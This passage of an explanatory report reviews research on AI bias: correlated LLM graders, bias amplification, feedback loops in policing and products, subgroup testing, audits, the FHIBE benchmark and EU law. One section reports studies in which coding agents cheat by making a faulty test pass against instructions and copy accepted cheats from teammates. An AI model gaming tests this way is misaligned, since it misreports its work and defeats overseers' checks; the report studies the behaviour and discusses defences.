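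Models used as graders also favour models that resemble them. Nine models graded the answers of 39 others in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025). Every grader gave higher marks to models whose answers were more like its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41 per cent of the time and the Llama model 51 per cent.

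A panel of graders might seem safer than one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, assembled nine models from seven families and gave them 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human raters had chosen. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

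effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of graders and φ is the average correlation between two graders' errors. Nine graders are worth nine independent votes if their errors are uncorrelated, but only one if their errors are perfectly correlated. The measured correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

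| Result for the panel | If errors were independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the majority vote | about 94% | 72.0% |
| Items that all nine got wrong | fewer than 1 | 51 |
| Error rate when all nine agreed | about 0.02% | 9.1% |

The best single grader was right 71.8 per cent of the time, so the other eight added almost nothing. Keeping only the best grader from each family reduced the panel to 1.9 effective votes, and asking the graders to reason step by step had a similar effect. Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. However, the panel still provided only 2.7 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed.

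Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth 5.8 independent votes on the same task. That figure is probably too high, because the calculation drew each label at random from the pool and so ignored any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes. Engineers on a development team may also share mistakes.

Newer graders have the same weakness. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing any text, with three recent language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. All four judged the same 5,003 items, such as whether a chatbot's reply met a given standard. Despite this difference in design, 96.0 per cent of the language models' verdicts repeated Jev's error on the items where it was most confidently wrong, compared with the 50.3 per cent that independent errors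 would produce.

The human labels may be part of the problem. On most of the rating scales, Jev and the language models all gave lower marks than people did, perhaps because the human raters followed conventions that nobody had written into the instructions. In that case, the automated graders shared incomplete instructions as well as a weakness in judgment, and a second opinion from another model would fix neither. When Rao and Callison-Burch passed Jev's least certain verdicts to one of the three language models, accuracy was at most 2.7 points higher than that of the best single grader, even with the most favourable cut-off for deciding which verdicts to pass on.

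## How errors grow after training

A model can enlarge a skew in its training data, and people's use of the model can enlarge it further. Suppose women make up 67 per cent of the cooks in a set of training photographs. If they make up 84 per cent of the cooks a model identifies in similar photographs, the model has enlarged the skew rather than just reproducing it. This is called bias amplification.

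### Why accuracy favours the majority

Suppose 67 per cent of the cooks in a set of photographs are women, and a model has to label each cook as a man or a woman with no clue except that the person is cooking. If it always answers "woman", it will be right 67 per cent of the time. If it answers "woman" for a random 67 per cent of the photographs, its answers will match the true proportion of women, but only 0.67 × 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.33, or about 56 per cent, will be right. Training for accuracy therefore pushes the model to answer "woman" every time, which raises women's share from 67 per cent of the cooks to 100 per cent of the answers. If half the photographs show the person's sex clearly and the model guesses only for the rest, women's share of its answers will be about 84 per cent.

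Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured the same rise, from 67 to 84 per cent, in a real model that named the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. The figures match the invented example by coincidence, but the cause is probably similar. Women's share of the people serving rose from 60 to 88 per cent. Across 212 activities, the skew grew by an average of 5 percentage points, and it tended to grow more in activities that were already strongly skewed. The skew grew in fewer than half of the activities.

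Zhao and colleagues reduced the effect without retraining the model. They adjusted its answers as a batch, trying to keep the ratio of men to women for each activity within five points of the ratio in the training data. This cut average amplification by 40.5 per cent, and by 47.5 per cent in a second task involving objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. The method leaves the skew from the training data in place, and it works only for attributes that someone has thought to measure.

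Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, object that Zhao and colleagues' measure mixes different types of amplification and ignores how common each group is overall. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, created two artificial groups by inverting some images and not others, then varied how strongly group and label were correlated. They used Wang and Russakovsky's replacement measure and still found amplification, so the effect is not just a product of the older measure.

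The models amplified the skew mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the label. Amplification was strongest early in training, when the models had learned the easy cue but not yet the harder one. When the label was easier to recognise instead, the models at first weakened the skew. Networks with very little capacity amplified the skew more than mid-sized ones, probably because they could use only the easiest cues, but amplification rose again in the largest networks. Beyond a certain amount, more training data reduced amplification. The most accurate setting did not give the least amplification, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy may unknowingly accept a larger skew.

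These experiments used image classifiers with two labels and two groups. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reports that studies of language models also typically find biases larger than those in the training data and argues that cleaner data alone is unlikely to remove these biases.

### Police records that depend on patrols

In a feedback loop, a model's outputs affect the data that later models learn from. Mathematical models and simulations show how such loops can arise, but there is much less evidence about how often they do in practice.

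Predictive policing software uses crime records to suggest where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes a simplified model with one officer and two districts. Each day the officer chooses a district at random, with the odds weighted by past records. If district A has 12 recorded crimes and district B has 10, the officer visits A with a probability of 12/22, or about 55 per cent. Crime is equally common in both districts, so a visit to either has the same chance of producing a new record, but crime is recorded only in the district the officer visits.

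District A gets 55 per cent of the patrols, so it also gets, on average, 55 per cent of the new records. The new data seem to confirm that A has more crime, and more years of data do not correct the mistake. Chance discoveries can also move the split in either direction, because each one makes another visit to the same district more likely. Ensign and colleagues show that A's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting records. With 12 and 10 records, the share has a 95 per cent chance of ending up between about 34 and 74 per cent. If the officer always went to the district with more records, B would never get another visit.

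When crime rates differ even slightly, the model eventually sends every patrol to the district with more crime. If patrols have a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in one district and 11 per cent in the other, a split proportional to crime would be 48 to 52, but the model's long-run split is 0 to 100. This shift may take too long to matter. If both districts start with the same number of records, the model's average growth rates imply that the higher-crime district's total must grow about 2,000-fold before it is twice the other's. Patrols concentrate faster when the difference in crime is larger or old records expire. Both conditions held in a simulation based on estimated drug use in Oakland, where patrols converged on one district within 1,000 days, although its share of the crime justified only 57 per cent of them.

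Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they do not depend on where officers patrol. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier Oakland district about 60 per cent of patrols instead of 57. But the formula assumes that residents of both districts report crime equally often. In a simulation of Bogotá described in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026), the software predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims reported less crime, regardless of how much crime occurred.

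To break the loop, Ensign and colleagues discard records of discovered crimes in proportion to patrols. If 90 per cent of patrols go to A, the police drop 90 per cent of the crimes they discover there and 10 per cent of those they discover in B. If the districts have equal crime, each then contributes the same number of records, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. In the Oakland simulation, this brought patrols close to the correct split. The police only have to change the data they give the software, but they have to keep patrolling both districts.

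Such a loop can also arise without software. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found similar feedback in ordinary hot-spots policing, which sends officers to areas with many past crimes. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than hot-spots policing over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some cases the extra patrols went to white neighbourhoods, so the direction of the bias depends on the city and its records.

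Field evidence is scarce. Semsar and colleagues describe a randomised trial in Los Angeles that compared days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas with days when human analysts chose them. The racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. This is some reassurance about replacing analysts with software, but the analysts may have had the same bias, and the trial did not examine the effects of years of retraining.

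### Users who leave

A company often retrains its product on data from current users, so people who give up on the product stop influencing it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model each group's numbers as

users next round = users now × share who stay + new users

where the share who stay falls as the group's error rate rises. Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups join every month, and that the share who leave each month equals their group's error rate. A group with a 5 per cent error rate will settle at 1,000/0.05, or 20,000 users, and one with a 10 per cent error rate at 10,000. The badly served group then supplies half as much data as the other. The next model gives it less weight and may serve it worse, so more of its members leave.

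The company may see its average error rate fall even though the product has not improved for anyone. In this example, the average would be 7.5 per cent with equal numbers of users, but it is 6.7 per cent after the departures.

The groups don't have to start out unequal. In one simulation, Hashimoto and colleagues gave two groups the same size and nearly the same accuracy. Small random differences accumulated, and after 500 rounds almost all the data came from one group. This kind of collapse requires that changes that help one group make the model worse for the other, and that users react strongly enough to errors. A model that can serve both groups well may avoid the loop.

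The researchers then tested autocomplete systems with 1,000 online workers. Each worker copied ten tweets, written in either African American English or standard American English, and said whether they would keep using the system. With ordinary training, 70 per cent of those who typed the African American English tweets said they would. With a form of robust optimisation that needs no record of who belongs to which group, 85 per cent did, and only slightly more of the other workers said they would stop. This method concentrates on the examples with the largest errors, which may include mislabelled or malicious ones.

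The researchers simulated the loop, using workers' actual answers to estimate how the user base would change, because a live experiment would have cost too much. The workers also typed tweets assigned to them, and people who say they intend to leave may not do so. A company could check for the effect by tracking whether users who see more errors leave more often, and weaken it by collecting test data from people who have stopped using the product.

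### People who learn from a biased system

A model can also change the judgments of the people who use it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) studied this in experiments with 1,401 participants.

In the main experiment, 50 people looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but the participants answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers gave that answer for 65 per cent of new sets. To find out why, the researchers varied the labels. The network reproduced the 3-point skew when they trained it on correct labels with 3 per cent switched to "more sad", but it answered "more sad" every time when they trained it on random labels with the same skew. As with the cooks, the less a model can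 learn from the images, the more it gains by giving the most common answer.

New participants judged 300 sets of faces and saw the network's answer to each set only after giving their own, so their initial answers were not simply copied from it. The share of initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 49.9 per cent before they had seen any of the network's answers to an average of 56.3 per cent afterwards, and reached 61.4 per cent in the last sixth of the experiment.

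In other versions, the participants saw answers from people, or the researchers misled them about the source. Each version had 50 participants.

| Actual source of the answers | What participants believed | Average rise in "more sad" answers, in points |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 |
| AI | Another person | 3.9 |
| People | AI | 2.5 |
| People | Another person | 0.9 (not significant) |

The network had more influence partly because its answers were more skewed and partly because participants thought they came from an AI.

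Glickman and Sharot also tested a commercial use of AI. They asked Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for pictures of financial managers, and 85 per cent of the results showed white men. When participants had to pick the probable financial manager from a row of six faces, they chose a white man 32.4 per cent of the time before viewing these pictures and 38.2 per cent afterwards. Participants who viewed abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

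These are observations of real people, but they cover only part of a loop. Nobody trained a second network on the more biased answers, and it is unknown how long the effect lasts. The same process can also improve people's judgment. In a task that involved moving dots, working with an accurate algorithm made people's own estimates more accurate. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, but the two effects were equally large, so people may not notice when they need to resist an algorithm's influence. The surest way to break this loop is to correct the model before people learn from it. A developer can also keep judgments made with the model's help out of the next model's training data.

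### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

AI agents that work in teams can learn from each other within minutes, without retraining. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments, with the design and main predictions fixed in advance. They covered 20,111 agents, most of them sessions of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and required agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that test's input. In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic checker labelled code in the record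 "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

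A shared record can therefore turn one gap in a checker into many failures. Suppose that each of 16 agents has a 4 per cent chance of cheating unprompted. If they work separately, fewer than one will cheat on average. If they share a record, any cheat the checker approves becomes an example for all of them. There is a 48 per cent chance that at least one agent cheats in the first round. If one does, about 15 of the 16 would cheat in the next round, at the rate Vaid measured. Adding agents makes it more likely that one finds the gap.

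Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not prevent it. When Vaid added a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them went on to cheat. The 34 per cent figure is hard to interpret because the experiment had no comparison group that saw an empty record. Elsewhere, 44 per cent of lone agents cheated after reading only the sentence about acceptance. The audit result is better evidence, and it suggests that agents can still learn how to pass the test from a rejected cheat.

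Warnings worked better before the record labelled the cheat as accepted. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82 per cent if it already labelled the cheat as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no labels, one planted cheat led 30 per cent of agents to cheat within a few rounds. Warnings from honest agents limited this to 12 per cent.

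The habit did not always carry over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

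Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models to cheat and showed their code to other models, some of which copied the method in most of their submissions. An earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so neither study supports a general ranking of developers. Together, the two studies are good evidence that cheating can spread between real models, but they do not show how often it spreads in ordinary work, because the researchers supplied the flawed tests and, in most cases, the first cheat.

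Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but nobody has tested this. Hu and colleagues found that code review reduced cheats in the finished work, though reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. Hidden tests also miss a cheat if the people who wrote them overlooked the same thing as the people who wrote the visible tests.

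## Testing for failures the designers did not expect

Developers usually test a model on examples they set aside before training. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training data, but it can't catch a fault that runs through the whole dataset, because a random sample of the data has the same fault, however many examples it contains. If 1 per cent of the photographs show darker-skinned women, so will about 1 per cent of the test photographs. If the label is medical spending, the test will count an accurate forecast of spending as a success. The COVID-19 models that recognised where an X-ray came from did almost perfectly on new images from the same places.

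### Groups and combinations of groups

Disaggregated evaluation keeps the average from hiding a small group's errors, but the result depends on how the tester groups people. In an invented example, a test includes the same number of people from each of four groups.

| Error rate | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| 50 and over | 9% | 1% | 5% |
| All ages | 5% | 5% | 5% |

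A company that reported errors by sex and then by age would find no difference if low error rates in some combined groups, such as older women, offset high rates in others, such as younger women. Errors rarely cancel out completely, but reporting one attribute at a time can still hide the highest error rates. In the Gender Shades audit, Microsoft's error rate was about 11 per cent for women and 13 per cent for darker-skinned people, but 21 per cent for darker-skinned women.

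Breaking down the results also does nothing about a wrong label, as the health-spending algorithm showed.

### How many trials a group needs

Suppose a system makes no errors in n independent trials with members of one group. If its true error rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5 per cent:

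(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Showing that the error rate is below 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 trials without a single error. For eight groups it takes about 2,400. Any errors raise the requirement.

| Errors observed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 |
| 1 | about 475 |
| 2 | about 630 |
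| 5 | about 1,050 |

Testing even a good system may require more than 300 trials, because a system with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 without a mistake.

Testing combinations of attributes multiplies the number of trials needed. Two sexes, four age bands and six skin types make 48 groups, which need 14,400 trials at 300 each, and testing each group in three kinds of lighting brings the total to 43,200. If the test sample mirrors the population, it takes 15,000 trials to get 300 from a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population. Testers therefore do better to recruit similar numbers from every group, then weight the results if they want an overall average.

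Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a system serves 48 groups equally well, and each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of suggesting a problem by accident, two or three groups will look badly served. The remedy is to test those groups again on new people. More photographs of the same people are not independent trials, because a system that fails on one photograph of a person is more likely to fail on the others.

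### Finding groups nobody listed

Disaggregating a model's results requires someone to name the groups, and the group it performs worst on may have nothing to do with age, sex or race. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) examined a model that detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, which treats the condition, and 0.77 for those who did not, so it performed worst on patients who had not yet been treated. The dataset did not record drains, so the researchers had to label them before they could measure the difference.

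Slice discovery automates part of this search. It turns each test example into a list of numbers, then looks for clusters of similar examples, called slices, on which the model makes many mistakes. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested their method, *Domino*, on 1,235 slices that they already knew to be weak. It found 36 per cent of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and could suggest a description of each slice in words. No such method can find a group that is absent from the test data, or detect a mistake by the model when the labels contain the same mistake.

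People can search for failures outside the dataset. In *Beat the Machine* (2015), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid workers to find examples that a model would get wrong, and paid them more the more confident the model was in its wrong answer. Confident mistakes are the hardest to find in normal use, because companies usually ask people to check only the cases the model is unsure about. The workers found more errors than standard methods did, and many more confident ones. The errors often covered whole areas that the model had missed, rather than isolated cases. However, this kind of search does not measure how common the errors are, and the workers could look only where they thought to look.

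Twitter's experience shows how much a company's own list of groups can leave out. In 2020 users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. Twitter replied that it had tested for racial and gender bias before release and found none. Its later analysis, *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), reported differences from equal treatment of 4 per cent in favour of white people and 8 per cent in favour of women.

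Twitter then held a bias bounty, a competition with prizes for finding harms in its cropping model. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, generated artificial faces and altered them until the model rated them more prominent. The changes tended to make the faces younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Other entrants reported that the model disadvantaged older and disabled people and favoured English text over Arabic. Twitter's published analysis had concentrated on race and sex, so the findings on age, weight, disability and language were largely new. However, a bounty covers only the systems a company chooses to open, and an effect on artificial faces may differ in size from the effect on real photographs.

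Users can also run an audit themselves. In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) gave 17 people without technical training a tool for examining a model that scores online comments for toxicity. Each person rated some comments. The tool then estimated how that person would rate many more and showed where the model's scores probably differed. The participants rediscovered problems that experts had reported and found less familiar ones, such as veiled hatred that the model missed and reclaimed slurs that it scored as toxic. Some disagreements will have been matters of taste, and 17 people are too few to establish which complaints are widely shared.

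None of these searches can prove that a system has no blind spots left. They are most useful for finding possible failures, which a tester can then check by recruiting a few hundred people from the group thought to be affected.

### Publishing companies' errors

Finding a failure does not guarantee that anyone will fix it. UK police chiefs, for example, reversed a threshold change that testing had prompted. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested whether publicly naming companies leads them to fix such failures. In August 2018 they repeated the Gender Shades test on the three companies it had named and on two it had not, Amazon and the small face recognition company Kairos.

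The original audit followed a disclosure procedure from computer security, where researchers tell a company about a flaw before they tell the public. The three companies received the results in December 2017, and the public learned their names the following February. IBM released a new version 66 days after the private warning, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190. The table shows how often each system assigned the wrong gender.

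| Company | Named in the first audit | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

The named companies reduced errors in every group that had room for improvement, so they did not help darker-skinned women by making the results worse for others. The speed of the changes undermines the excuse that dark skin is too hard to photograph well.

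The evidence that publicity caused the improvement is good but incomplete. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their new versions. But Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 results for Amazon or Kairos, so those two may have improved as well, from a worse starting point. Five companies are also too few to separate the effect of being named from other differences between them.

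It is harder to tell whether the named companies improved only on the published test. They could not have trained on its photographs, because the auditors had not shared them with any company. But the first study described the benchmark in enough detail for others to rebuild it, and IBM tested the new version of its system on a replica. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the rate Raji and Buolamwini measured. They attributed the difference mainly to IBM's decision to count only answers in which its system was at least 99 per cent confident, which left out difficult cases and made the error rate look smaller.

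Raji and Buolamwini accept that the new versions may do worse on other faces, and they recommend a second balanced dataset to find out. The benchmark consisted of official portraits from three African and three Nordic countries, so a low error rate on it is little evidence of how well a system handles, say, Indian women photographed in poor light. Their calculation also leaves out any face that a system failed to detect, so a system that often missed dark faces would look more accurate than it was. Microsoft's 1.5 per cent error rate comes from about four mistakes among some 270 women, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.4 to 3.8 per cent.

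The improvement was probably real, since a fall of up to 30 points is far beyond chance and the companies did not have the test images. It is unknown how far the improvement extended beyond gender classification, and NIST still found large gaps in face matching the following year. An audit that names companies can get them to fix what it measures, so the choice of what to measure matters more.

### A benchmark built with consent

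Developers need photographs of many kinds of people to check a vision model for bias, but most available collections came from the web without the subjects' permission. According to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025), some developers therefore did not check at all. The company's alternative, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), is a set of photographs for testing models rather than training them, submitted by people who consented and were paid.

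FHIBE contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or regions, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The researchers compared it with 27 existing datasets and concluded that it set a higher standard for diversity and consent. Participants reported their own age, ancestry and pronouns, so nobody had to guess these from a photograph. The records also cover hairstyle, lighting, weather and camera, which helps testers find the cause of a difference between groups.

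Hutiri and Hoag (2025) report in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that the images cost about $308,500, and that quality checks, legal services and the data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total is roughly $380 for each person pictured, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers over several years. A large technology company can easily afford this but many university groups cannot, which is a reason to share the benchmark, as Sony has done free of charge.

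The project's own paper, *FHIBE*, reports that models tended to do better on younger people and those with lighter skin, though results varied by model and task. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, got people's gender wrong because of their hairstyles. BLIP-2, which answers questions about images, disproportionately linked people of African ancestry with rural settings, and some of its toxic answers linked them with crime. A test of face detection alone would have missed these problems with CLIP and BLIP-2.

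FHIBE also has blind spots. Its designers aimed for similar numbers of people in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but older people and those with lighter skin remained under-represented. Even an equal split would have given only about 40 people per group. A model that made no errors on 40 people could still have a true error rate of 7.5 per cent for that group, so the benchmark can reveal large failures but can't rule out small ones.

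Recruitment narrowed the range of people further. Participants had to pass a short English test, and residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions and four US states could not take part. The team also left out children. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), Xiang, who led the project, explains that photographs of children would have made the benchmark more useful and diverse but raised difficult questions of privacy and rights. Testing on children is particularly important because face matching produces more false positives for them than for middle-aged adults.

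FHIBE's terms of use forbid applying it to some of the most consequential systems, even to evaluate them. Hutiri and Hoag list law enforcement, emotion recognition and certain high-risk uses in work, education and immigration among the prohibited uses. The rule protects participants from helping to improve systems they might object to, but it also prevents a police force from using the benchmark to check whether its software misidentifies people like the participants.

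### Privacy and fair testing

The restrictions on FHIBE reflect a wider conflict. Xiang (2022), in *Being "Seen" Versus "Mis-Seen"*, argues that people want AI systems to recognise them correctly but do not want the systems' developers to hold data about them. Being absent from the data, or "unseen", does not necessarily protect people from surveillance, because police have used face recognition on people whom it recognises poorly, who are then "mis-seen". In 2019 a false match led to the arrest of Nijeer Parks, a Black man who spent ten days in jail and paid nearly $5,000 for his defence.

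IBM ran into this conflict when it tried to reduce bias. Its Diversity in Faces dataset was more varied than earlier collections, and researchers at first welcomed it. Then journalists pointed out that the photographs came from the website Flickr. The licences allowed copying, but the people pictured had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset. Some of them sued Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which had used the dataset, under an Illinois privacy law. The controversy was part of why IBM gave up face recognition. The same law may explain why Illinois was one of the states where Sony did not recruit, though Hutiri and Hoag give no reason.

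Labelling people is a separate problem, because testers cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to which. IBM had no record of race, so it measured skin colour and the proportions of the face and skull, a method that Xiang thinks could be misused. For another dataset, FairFace, online workers guessed people's demographic attributes, and photographs they could not agree on were discarded. This is likely to remove people who do not fit the categories neatly, such as those of mixed ancestry, who may be among the hardest for a model to classify.

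Xiang reviews several ways to ease the conflict, including trusted third parties that collect the data, artificial images and informed consent. She favours considering a legal right not to be disproportionately mis-seen, which would give people a claim when a system works badly for them, whether or not a company held their data. FHIBE shows that informed consent is workable for a test set of about 2,000 people, but not that it could supply the millions of images developers often use for training.

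Some critics object to the goal of making face recognition work equally well for everyone. A system that recognises minority members more accurately will wrongly implicate fewer of them in crimes, but it will also be better at identifying those who attend a protest or a place of worship. Every false negative gives a small protection to someone the authorities want to track, and a fairer system removes that protection. Raji and Buolamwini also warn that more equal error rates do not remove the potential for abuse or the threat to privacy.

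The objection is sound for surveillance but much weaker for other uses. Xiang points out that a ban on police use would resolve the conflict over surveillance, whereas nobody benefits when a self-driving car fails to detect a pedestrian. The objection also applies to using an accurate system, not to testing one. Publishing error rates can strengthen the case for restrictions, and several American campaigns for limits on police face recognition cited Gender Shades. But a good test result shows only how well a system works, which is not enough to justify police surveillance.

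### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act makes some of this testing compulsory for high-risk systems, which include remote face recognition and many hiring tools. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. Developers must examine the data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take measures against any they find. They must also identify gaps in the data and consider where and in what setting people will use the system.

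Two less prominent provisions of Article 10 address failures that simply counting people would miss. Developers must state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, which might have made the makers of the health-spending algorithm write down that they were using spending to stand for need. They must also pay special attention to biases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as in predictive policing. But Article 10 does not specify a sample size, a maximum error rate or a list of groups, so a developer can fulfil much of the duty on paper without testing a group it has not noticed.

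Bias testing often needs data on race or health, which EU privacy law protects especially strictly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the permission to process such data for this purpose into a new Article 4a and widened it. The permission had covered only developers of high-risk systems, but now also covers organisations that use those systems, as well as developers and users of other AI. They may process sensitive data only when strictly necessary and when other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not work. They must also secure the data and delete it after correcting the bias. The EU's data protection bodies had asked for strict limits of this kind in January 2026, according to the National Law Review.

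Under one condition of Article 4a, no other party may receive or access the sensitive data, which may hinder independent testing. An outside auditor would presumably have to collect its own data or rely on the company's results. The article also does not require testing of systems outside the high-risk category.

The permission is already in force, but the duties in Article 10 are not. The Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as face recognition, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

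The EU's main justification for the delay is that the technical standards are late. A developer that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law, so the standards could have given "sufficiently representative" a practical meaning. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that the EU has only gained time. Raposo considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, but someone who wants stricter testing could make the same complaint, since the meaning of "sufficiently representative" is as uncertain as before.

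Most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. An EU police force that starts using a face recognition system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before Article 10 applies. A private company that starts using one at the same time may never have to meet the article's requirements if it does not significantly change the design.

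## Diverse teams and outside participants: what the evidence shows

A test covers only the groups and failures that someone thought to include, so it matters who helps design it. The usual argument for inclusive development teams has three steps: people with different experience notice different errors, they have enough authority to get those errors fixed, and the system works better as a result. If any step fails, a company with a diverse team can still sell a faulty product. Researchers have mostly tested these steps one at a time.

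### What people notice

Programmers check some results more carefully than others. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, tested this on candidates for research jobs at a large international economic organisation. Their coding task randomly gave candidates who made a certain simple mistake either an expected or an unexpected result. Candidates were more likely to catch the mistake when the result was unexpected.

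What surprises people depends on their beliefs. A developer who assumes that women are worse at maths has little reason to recheck a model that predicts this, while a colleague who doubts the assumption may look for a bug. This is an inference, because the experiment varied only the results and not the candidates' backgrounds.

Relevant knowledge is also not enough by itself. Developers used health spending as a measure of need, although they could have learned from published research not to. Somebody has to connect what they know about the world with a particular line of the specification, and a team member who never sees the choice of label cannot do that.

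### An experiment with 400 engineers

The most direct test of whether programmers' backgrounds affect the bias of their models is a field experiment from Columbia University. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 engineers each build an algorithm to predict people's maths performance from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. Each engineer applied the algorithm to 20,000 people who were not in the training data, which produced 8.2 million predictions. The researchers measured errors against these people's real test scores. They also had the algorithms assess pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender.

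The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups. Three groups received biased training data, with gaps that real data often have. The study's conference abstract, also titled *Biased Programmers?* (2020), calls this data a "dataset of convenience", made up of people who fit common expectations about who is good at maths.

| Training data | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | None | Baseline for comparison |
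| Representative | None | Less bias, and engineers worked longer |
| Biased | A reminder that algorithms can be biased | Better accuracy, mostly from less random error and not from less bias |
| Biased | The reminder and a short, jargon-free guide to correcting unrepresentative data | Less bias from engineers who understood the guide, but most did not follow it and did worse than those who had only the reminder |

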